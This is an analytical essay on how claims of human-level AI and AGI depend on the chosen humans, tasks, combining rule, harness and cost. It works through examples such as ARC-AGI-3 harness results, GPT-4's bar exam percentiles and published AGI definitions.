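# Defining human-level AI, and how small design changes move a system across the line

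## What a claim of human-level performance compares

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) matches humans at a stated set of tasks. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that equals humans at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Forecasters, lawyers and safety researchers often write about both as if there were a single point that a machine has or has not passed.

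In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Astra had just scored close to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for AI) made by ARC Prize. ARC Prize, which had the same test results as Brockman, called the score a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

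### Five blanks to fill

Neither side need have got a fact wrong. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, met the announcement with a run of questions, which appear in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026): which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, with what tools or memory? Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds nearly the same gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", since a reader has to guess the humans, the tasks and the conditions. Much earlier AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, asked whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count. These questions mostly leave out how to merge many results into one verdict. With that added, a claim of human-level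 performance has five parts:

- a system, meaning the exact thing under test;
- a comparison group, meaning the humans on the other side, such as typical adults, trained workers or the best living experts;
- a set of tasks;
- a combining rule, which turns many task scores into one verdict, such as "better at every task" or "better on average";
- conditions, meaning the price, time and tools that each side may use.

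Conditions overlap a little with the system, because a limit on money or time also limits what the machine can do. They still need a separate category because they apply to the humans too.

Take the everyday remark that machine translation is human-level. Suppose a panel of readers marks translations out of 100, and suppose the marks come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Machine | Bilingual adult | Professional translator |
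|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant menu | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| News story | 90 | 65 | 88 |
| Legal contract | 60 | 55 | 92 |

The machine scores higher than bilingual adults on all three tasks, so by that comparison machine translation is human-level. Against professionals, the answer depends on whether the rule counts tasks or compares averages. The machine scores higher on two of the three tasks, but its average is 80 and theirs is about 88. Without the contract, the averages become 90 for the machine and 86.5 for the professionals. If the contract stays but the professionals get ten minutes for it instead of a day, and their mark falls to 50, the machine scores higher on every task. It also does so if the professionals keep the full day but the machine gets a legal glossary that raises its contract mark to 95. Changing any one of the five parts of the comparison can reverse the verdict, so "machine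 translation is human-level" is neither true nor false until someone specifies all five.

In conversation this does little harm, because context fills in the blanks. When a traveller makes the remark over a menu, her listener knows what she means. The blanks also don't matter at the extremes. A machine that beat every human at every task, cheaply and at once, would be at least human-level however they were filled in, and a pocket calculator would fall short under any definition that required much besides arithmetic. The blanks matter only in the wide range between these extremes, where present systems fall.

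Filling in the parts also takes judgement that measurement can't supply. AI Impacts imagines a machine that replaces every hairdresser by giving a slightly worse haircut at a tiny price. If that machine fails the test, then AI could put all humans out of work without ever being human-level. If it passes, the test needs a limit on how much worse the work can be, and that limit is hard to set. Aguilera Briones goes further, arguing that more evidence about what systems can do will not alone end the dispute over AGI, because rival definitions reflect different views of what is worth achieving. That seems right about choosing how to fill in the parts, but once people agree on that, they can test whether a system qualifies.

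ARC Prize published one such claim alongside its refusal to call Astra AGI. It compared Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and inside a particular piece of supporting software, with people from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The tasks were the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels. The comparison did not include time or money.

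A claim this specific is useful because it is easy to dispute. The median for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so Astra was compared with successful players, probably a stiffer standard than the typical visitor would set. Adding price to the conditions would also require choosing how to price human effort. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. It also calculated that powering a human brain with mains electricity would cost 0.067 cents per game. These two prices for the same effort differ by a factor of about 19,000.

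### What "level" assumes

The word "level" implies that abilities lie along one line, so that of any two performers, either one is higher or the two are equal. This holds for one task with one score, but it can fail with several tasks. Write one performer's scores as a list (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) and another's as (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ). The first is clearly at least as good as the second if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every task i. If each is ahead on some tasks, as with the machine and the professional translator, the scores alone don't put either on top. A combining rule ranks them by reducing each list to a single result, and different rules can rank them differently.

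This is a practical problem because present AI systems are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, a profile that people in the field often call "jagged". Before Astra's release, Brockman predicted that AGI was "still going to be jagged". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his remarks alongside an observation from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models which solve complex mathematics also struggle with "some very dumb problems". In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took this as the arrival of superintelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical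 Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post. One reader objected that the teenager had 17 years of training first, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Whether or not the proof holds, a better measurement of Claude would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which tasks belong in the set and what counts as practice.

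AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every skill, a machine with uneven skills won't qualify until its weakest skill reaches human level. By then it will be much better than a human at many of the others, so the first machine to qualify might look "very super-human". A looser rule that lets strengths make up for weaknesses admits too much. Under that rule, a good microscope could qualify because a company will pay more for it than for a person working by eye, even though nobody thinks a microscope is a mind.

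Claims of human-level performance also differ in how much breadth they require. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those early language models. Someone who requires both breadth and skill will put the date much later, even if they agree with him about what the machines did.

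Even on a single task, the type of scale used for the score matters. An ordinal scale gives only rank, like finishing places in a race, which show who came first but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as long" is meaningful. Formally, an ordinal scale keeps all its information under any relabelling that preserves order, an interval scale only under changes of the form ax + b, and a ratio scale only under changes of the form ax, where a is positive.

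Comparing averages makes sense only if equal gaps between marks represent equal differences in quality. If the translation panel's marks are only ranks, any other set of numbers in the same order would be just as valid. For example, 60, 85, 88, 90 and 92 could become 80, 81, 82, 95 and 96. The translations would keep their order, but the machine would now average 90 and the professional about 86, whereas the professional was ahead before. The result under the rule "better at most tasks" would not change, because it depends only on who scored higher on each task.

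The count of actions in ARC-AGI-3 is on a ratio scale, so ARC Prize can meaningfully report that Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. This doesn't imply that Astra is twice as intelligent, because inferring intelligence from action counts requires a theory that connects the two. IQ supports such ratios even less, because it places a person relative to others of the same age and has no true zero. Before Astra, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI. Taken literally, that percentage requires equal steps, an agreed starting point and an agreed finish. He presumably meant it as a figure of speech, but many people plan around such figures.

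### What counts as the system

The core of a modern AI system is a model, which consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, including how many layers it has and which numbers feed into which. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts gradually to improve the outputs. Together, the architecture and weights determine a function from an input, such as a page of text, to an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. By itself, a language model only computes this function. It keeps no record of the last request, and it cannot open a file or press a key.

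A system's performance also depends on its harness and its running budget. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. The budget is the amount of computing the system may use on a task, for instance to reason at length before answering. Changing either can make the same weights behave very differently. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 17.5 percent there at the low reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning effort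 set to none in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how two harness settings affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the remaining record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same measure. On those figures, the two settings closed about seven-tenths of the gap to the average human without any change to the model's weights.

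ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fair. ARC Prize defends its bare interface because it puts companies on an equal footing, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on those terms. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to use retained reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so the bare interface handicaps them in a way that ordinary users never encounter. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm the size of the effect. Human testers could remember what they had just tried, but had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize treats results from a third harness, which lets Astra write and run code, as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It seems a mistake to look for a true score of the weights alone, because they can't play a game of many moves without some harness.

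So a claim of human-level performance has to name the whole system tested, including the harness. Many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's, compared its score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against a related mistake, crediting Astra with that proof. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

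The first question is whether anyone can fill in the five parts so that they define a meaningful line, a capability threshold at which a system enters a new category for reasons that people care about. The second is how easily a small design change, meaning any change to how people build or run a system, can move it across that line. The answers affect each other. For example, if changing a memory setting is enough to move a system across, anyone who bases a contract or safety rule on the line will want to know who controls that setting.

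## How the choice of humans, tasks, combining rule and price moves the line

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new language model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. The announcement didn't specify which test-takers, and the same score falls in the bottom half of a different group.

### Which humans

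Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, first took OpenAI's reported score of 298 out of 400 as given and changed only the people. His estimates are percentiles, meaning the percentage of each group that GPT-4 outscored:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
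| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

OpenAI gave no source for its figure, but it matches a chart of people who sat the Illinois exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Repeaters also make up about 23 percent of July candidates nationally, and they score about 16 points below first-timers on the multiple-choice half. When Martínez used national figures to exclude repeaters, GPT-4 dropped to the 62nd percentile.

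Simple arithmetic then gives the last row. About 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscored 62 percent of first-timers, so half of the people it beat had failed. Of the 69 percent who passed, it beat the other 31, and 31 out of 69 is 45 percent. (Martínez's abstract puts this figure at 48.)

These are estimates, because the exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. The researchers who ran the original simulated exam rejected the conclusion of his 2023 draft, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez also doubts the essay score, because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric and reported no training as bar examiners.

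The February chart did describe real candidates, but hardly anyone who read "top 10 percent of test-takers" would have pictured a group full of people who had failed the exam before. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez's advice to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who passed if the question is how it compares with an actual lawyer. That seems right. A client deciding whether to consult a model instead of a lawyer should look at the last row, and probably at its essay column, since lawyers write more than they answer multiple-choice questions.

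Fields also differ in what they call superhuman. In chess, people used the word for machines that could beat the best player alive, as IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. On language benchmarks it often means only that a model beats average human accuracy, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes.

One response is to treat human level as a range instead of a single point. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, outscored about 2 percent of first-time bar candidates, and GPT-4 outscored 62 percent. Somewhere between those scores is the typical candidate's, but nothing about the exam makes that point special. J. Storrs Hall, in his book *Beyond AI* (2007), treated human ability as a range that machines would pass through. He called AI below the range "hypohuman", AI on its way across "diahuman" (from the Greek for "through"), and AI just above it "epihuman".

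Hall's band of human scores describes GPT-4 better than a single point does. It removes the need to pick one person as the standard, but someone still has to decide whose scores mark the bottom and top. If young children are included, for instance, machines entered the band much earlier. Each skill has to be measured separately, because a machine can be above the band in arithmetic and below it in carpentry. The time machines take to cross the band also varies by task.

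### How well anyone measured the humans

Choosing a human comparison group is of little use if nobody has tested that group properly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 32.4 percent compared models with a human baseline, meaning scores from people on the same kind of task. Only 16 percent used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results, so a two-point lead over humans or another model might often be noise.

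Even where human baselines exist, they can be weak. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which machines had overtaken the human scores. On nearly every task, the machines answered the full test while humans answered a sample, in one case 3 percent of the questions. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour on average. On another, where each answer was either right or wrong, the humans erred 18.2 percent of the time, and nobody had recorded their pay. Often there was no description of who the people were. These benchmarks are older, but much of the early talk of superhuman language ability came from them.

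Bad pay and poor instructions make humans look worse than they are, while other practices, such as combining several people's answers, make them look better. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score is based on a majority vote of five workers. If each of five people answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. A machine that scores 88 percent would then do better than each of the five people but still fall below the reported human score.

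Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the same ambiguity in a contest that Epoch, a research institute, held at MIT in 2025. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22 percent, which beat the average team's 19 percent. But it fell short of the roughly 35 percent that the teams solved together, counting every problem that at least one team got right. Epoch considers the combined figure too generous, because it gives humans eight attempts at each problem and the model one. The average probably understates human ability, because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch's own estimate of human performance in the contest was 20 to 30 percent, a range that includes o4-mini's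 score. Later models have long since overtaken o4-mini, but combining people's scores is still difficult.

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test made of coloured-grid puzzles, has several human levels. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but they had discarded the puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, so the human score by this standard had to be 100 percent. People solved 66 percent of the individual grids they attempted, or 75 percent when counted by puzzle. The Decoder gives the average test-taker's score as 60 percent, and reports that a system built by the company Poetiq on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed it with 75 percent. That system is above the average test-taker, about level with the success rate per puzzle, and well below the two-person standard.

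Even a careful baseline can't help much where people disagree about the right answer. *HUME* (2025) compares human annotators with 13 models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The humans came fourth overall. Many of the differences between models and humans appeared on datasets where the annotators often disagreed with each other. A model can pick up the habits of whoever wrote the answer key, in which case a "superhuman" score may mean only that it matches the key better than a new reader would.

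The remedy is mostly record-keeping. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, would have developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Readers could then see who was in the comparison group, although this won't settle who belongs in it.

### Which tasks, and how to combine them

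AI Impacts suggests that most people care about economically valuable skills, or sometimes a narrower set, such as the ability to do AI research. The machine does not have to look human. But requiring all economically valuable skills is too strict. If a few diners will always prefer a human waiter, a machine would fail the test because it could not replace every waiter, even though this would make little practical difference. The list of tasks therefore needs some exceptions, and the definition needs a rule for combining results on the remaining tasks.

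The combining rule matters most for a machine with uneven skills. Suppose a typical adult scores 100 on each of four skills. A machine scores 140, 90, 60 and 20, an average of 77.5, and gains 10 points a year on every skill. The table shows how long it takes to become "human-level" under four rules. It also shows the results when the standard is an expert's score of 130, and when the standard stays at 100 but engineers add a tool that raises only the weakest skill, by 30 points.

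| Rule: the machine must match humans on... | Adult (100) | Expert (130) | Adult (100), with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| any skill | now | now | now |
| half the skills | 1 year | 4 years | 1 year |
| the average | 2.25 years | 5.25 years | 1.5 years |
| every skill | 8 years | 11 years | 5 years |

Even with the same machine, rate of progress and adult standard, the date when the machine counts as human-level ranges from today to eight years from now. When it first qualifies on every skill, its scores are 220, 170, 140 and 100, which average 157.5, and the lowest only just matches a typical adult's.

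Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, used this kind of overshoot to argue that the term "human-level" misleads people by suggesting a machine that competes with humans on even terms. Her example was arithmetic, where any such machine would start out well ahead.

Let b be the human standard, m the machine's average score, w its weakest score, and r its yearly gain on each skill. The machine passes the "average" rule after (b − m)/r years and the "every skill" rule after (b − w)/r years. The wait between the two is (m − w)/r, here 57.5/10 or 5.75 years. It doesn't depend on b, so it is the same whether the standard is set by experts or typical adults. On the day the machine passes on every skill, its average overshoots the standard by m − w, or 57.5 points. Both the wait and the overshoot grow with the gap between the machine's average and weakest scores. Only a machine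 with equal scores on every skill would pass both rules on the same day and be human-level in the sense most people picture.

The tool column shows that which design changes matter also depends on the combining rule. Adding 30 points to the weakest skill brings "every skill" three years closer and "average" nine months closer, but doesn't change "half the skills", which depends on the second-best score. If the engineers instead add 30 points to the skill at 90, the machine passes "half the skills" at once, "average" again falls to 1.5 years, and "every skill" stays at eight years. Adding 30 points to the strongest skill changes only "average". Improving the weakest skill stops helping "every skill" after 40 points, because two skills are then tied at 60 and improving only one of them leaves "every skill" at four years.

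A company that wants to reach a milestone soon has a reason to find out how its system's scores will be combined before deciding what to build. If the scores are averaged, it can improve whichever skills are cheapest to improve, but if the system must pass on every skill, the company has to fix the worst weakness, however dull or expensive that is.

Redrawing the list of tasks, with no change to the machine, can shorten the wait for human-level AI as much as engineering can. If someone splits the strongest skill into two, both at 140, the machine's average rises from 77.5 to 90 and the wait under the averaging rule falls from 2.25 years to one. If someone drops the weakest skill as unimportant, the wait under the "every skill" rule falls from eight years to four. Makers of real benchmarks face this choice when they decide, say, whether algebra and geometry are one subject or two.

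The example is simplified. Real skills don't improve at one steady rate, and if the weakest stops improving, a system may never meet the "every skill" standard. Averaging assumes that a point on one skill is worth the same as a point on another. Tools can also help several skills at once, or help one and hinder another. Jobs often require several skills together, so a machine that drafts superb contracts but can't tell which client it is working for is less useful as a lawyer than its average score suggests.

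The most important omission may be that real adults are better at some skills than others, while the "typical adult" is average at all of them. Suppose half of all adults score at least 100 on each skill. If the skills were unrelated, only one adult in 16 would reach 100 on all four, and about one in a million would on twenty. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so the true shares are higher, but many ordinary people would still fail a test that requires the typical adult's level on every skill. If the test requires expert level on every skill, nobody passes. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as matching top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence. It may be sensible to watch for, but "human-level" is an odd name for it, because it is closer to what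 a large group of experts would have if someone could merge them.

A looser standard, "competitive with a human", would let strengths make up for weaknesses, but it would also count AI Impacts' microscope as human-level. A system can be worth as much as a human without having the traits that make people care about the milestone, such as agency, superior thinking or a tendency to push humans out of work. AI Impacts therefore keeps the demanding standard, but warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. In the four-skill example, the machine matches adults on three skills after four years, so employers who need only those three have no reason to wait another four years for the fourth.

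### At what price

The machine in the example also had no running cost. Grace points out that people use "human-level AI" both for a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human. They often imagine the two arriving together, although the first could come years earlier.

The time a machine takes to reach the human price depends on how expensive it is at first and how fast its price falls. If the ten-billion-dollar-a-year machine from AI Impacts does the work of one person who costs $100,000 a year, it is 100,000 times too expensive. A machine that costs R times as much as a human, and whose price falls by a factor of k each year, reaches the human price after log R / log k years. The AI Impacts machine would therefore take five years if its price fell tenfold each year, and nearly 17 if its price halved each year. AI Impacts observed that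 few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short wait, but cautioned that an early human-level system might be both more expensive than that and much slower.

A machine that matches humans at any cost could change how governments and the public react to AI, and AI Impacts adds that reaching this level is also relevant to whether such a system might seize resources illicitly. The effects on jobs and economic growth depend on whether machines can match humans at the price of human labor. AI Impacts surveys researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers.

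*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, December 2024) reports how a preview version of OpenAI's o3 performed at two budgets on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the coloured-grid puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 percent at $4,560 a puzzle, about 900 times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. ARC Prize judged o3 to be "arguably approaching human-level performance" on this kind of task, though not yet economical.

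Even that ratio is uncertain. ARC Prize calculated $4,560 from the price of a later OpenAI model, while Chollet and colleagues used an earlier estimate of $20,000 for the same run. The price of such performance also fell quickly. A year later, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* described GPT-5.2's efficiency gain on this benchmark as "stark".

Some tests set a cost limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and a similar limit for ARC-AGI-1 admitted the cheaper o3 run but not the expensive one. These limits exclude systems that rely on heavy spending, but cost can also depend on things that have little to do with ability. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that cost $19.69 per puzzle on the public set and $38.99 on ARC Prize's official set. According to the paper, this was probably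 because many requests to OpenAI's servers failed and had to be sent and paid for again.

Price can also depend on the length of the task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord divided the cost of running an AI agent by the hours a human would need for the same software task. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, in human working time. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which was the rate he used for a human engineer. For o3, the cost ranged from $40 an hour at its cheapest to $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, where it failed half the time.

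By these figures, GPT-5 was much cheaper than a human on short tasks and no cheaper on longer ones, so whether even this one model worked "at human cost" depended on the length of the task. Ord takes the data as moderate evidence that what agents can do is growing faster than what they can do affordably. He also warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high. If so, GPT-5 still cost much less than a human on two-hour tasks.

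## Published definitions and their verdicts on the same systems

The three best-known written definitions of AGI omit the cost of running a machine but specify most of the other details needed to test one. A reader can treat each definition as a procedure that sets which tasks to collect, which people to compare the machine with, and how to combine the results to decide whether it passes.

The definitions give very different results for GPT-4, though the people applying them could all be right about what it was able to do. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted it and its rivals as AGI because of their breadth. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), placed the language models of that generation on the lowest of five levels. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), scored GPT-4 at 27 percent.

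### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform or how to count "most".

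Whether a system passes can depend on how work is measured. Suppose desk work takes up 40 percent of an economy's working hours but earns 60 percent of its wages, and hands-on work makes up the rest. A system that outperforms people at all desk work but no hands-on work passes if "most" refers to wages and fails if it refers to hours. If the definition excludes hands-on work, the system passes either way. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI meant to exclude it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

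A measure based on share of wages also shifts as machines improve. Once software translates contracts for almost nothing, people stop paying much for translation, and it becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work. The system then gets less credit for a skill it still has. To avoid this, the definition would have to use the list of work as it stood on a particular date.

Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, although creativity can produce some through books and films. They also point out that a system produces economic value only after somebody deploys it, so a machine able to do most jobs could fail to meet the definition because the law barred it from doing them. The charter's wording doesn't quite require deployment, because a system could outperform people in a trial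 without ever taking a job.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues rate a system on two dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle, and performance is how well it does them compared with people. Above "No AI", there are five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better;
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults;
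- Expert: at least the 90th percentile;
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile;
- Superhuman: better than every human.

Morris and colleagues call a system a Competent AGI, for instance, when it performs at the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They do not require physical tasks. They count what a system can do in a demonstration, even if no one has deployed it. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall.

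This standard is stricter than it may look because the comparison group is "skilled adults". A model that writes clumsy Welsh does better than nearly everyone alive, but the comparison group for Welsh includes only people who know the language.

The word "most" makes the standard looser in another way. If it means more than half, a system is Competent when it reaches the 50th percentile on more than half of the tasks, however badly it does on the rest. Out of 100 tasks, a system at the 50th percentile on 51 and hopeless at the other 49 would be Competent, while one at the 99th percentile on 49 and the 20th on 51 would not. Morris and colleagues soften this a little by treating the ability to learn as a prerequisite for generality, so a system that couldn't learn might fail however many tasks it passed.

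Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition nearest to Exceptional AGI, which means they read "outperform humans" as beating about 99 percent of skilled adults. If the phrase means beating a typical worker, the charter belongs near Competent AGI, two levels lower. The framework lets people state what they disagree about, but it can't yet classify a system precisely. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would require a standard set of tasks, and they call their own placements approximate.

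In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a "cognitive taxonomy" that would measure AI on ten human faculties, including reasoning and social cognition. Kahn (2026) reported the same month, in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, that recent papers had proposed new ways to measure AGI and found that no system had reached it.

### Ten domains at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on which scores tend to rise and fall together in a century of test results. Each of ten broad domains is worth 10 percent of the total score, divided among smaller tests within that domain, and a system that scores 100 percent counts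 as AGI.

Many of the tests are easy for people. To check long-term memory storage, a tester might ask about the plot of a film that the system watched the previous weekend. To check speed, a tester might ask it to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
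| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment. None came from long-term memory.

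The total is a weighted sum. If sᵢ is the fraction of the available points that a system earns in domain i, and wᵢ is the weight of that domain, the total is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀, where the weights add up to 1. A system that scores zero on long-term memory storage can't score more than 1 minus the weight of that domain. With equal weights this ceiling is 90 percent, however good the system becomes at everything else. Other weights move both the ceiling and the scores:

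| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ceiling without memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| Memory storage dropped, nine equal domains | 30% | 63% | 100% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning at 20% each, the other six sharing 20% | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| Memory storage at 30%, the other nine sharing 70% | 21% | 44% | 70% |

GPT-5 could get any score from 0 to 100 percent depending on how the domains are weighted, because it scores zero in one domain and full marks in two others. No weighting could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain. The conclusion that GPT-5 is closer to AGI than GPT-4 is therefore much safer than the conclusion that GPT-5 is 57 percent of the way there.

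The weights also do not affect whether a system counts as AGI. As long as every domain has some weight, a total of 100 percent requires full marks in all ten, so the line follows the strict "every task" rule. Under a "most domains" rule, a system with full marks in six domains and zero in the other four would pass with a total of 60. GPT-5 has 57, although its points are spread differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A sum fits that comparison poorly, because each point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten fractions) fits better, since one zero makes the whole score zero, as it would for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. If GPT-5 gained one point for memory storage and nothing else changed, its sum would rise from 57 to 58, while its geometric mean would rise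 from 0 to about 49 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible configurations, and warn that a system scoring 90 percent with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that the total hides. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. Their examples are specific to English, their knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and they leave out physical skills. They also say that 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, and that a college degree doesn't imply this. Many well-educated adults would therefore presumably fall short of the line, even though it is named after them.

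The scores also depend on the grader, because Hendrycks and colleagues supply descriptions and examples instead of a fixed set of questions. This lets testers use the best material available and prevents companies from simply training their models on the answers, but two careful testers may arrive at different totals. Some psychologists also criticize the underlying theory, and the paper cites a 2019 critique by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

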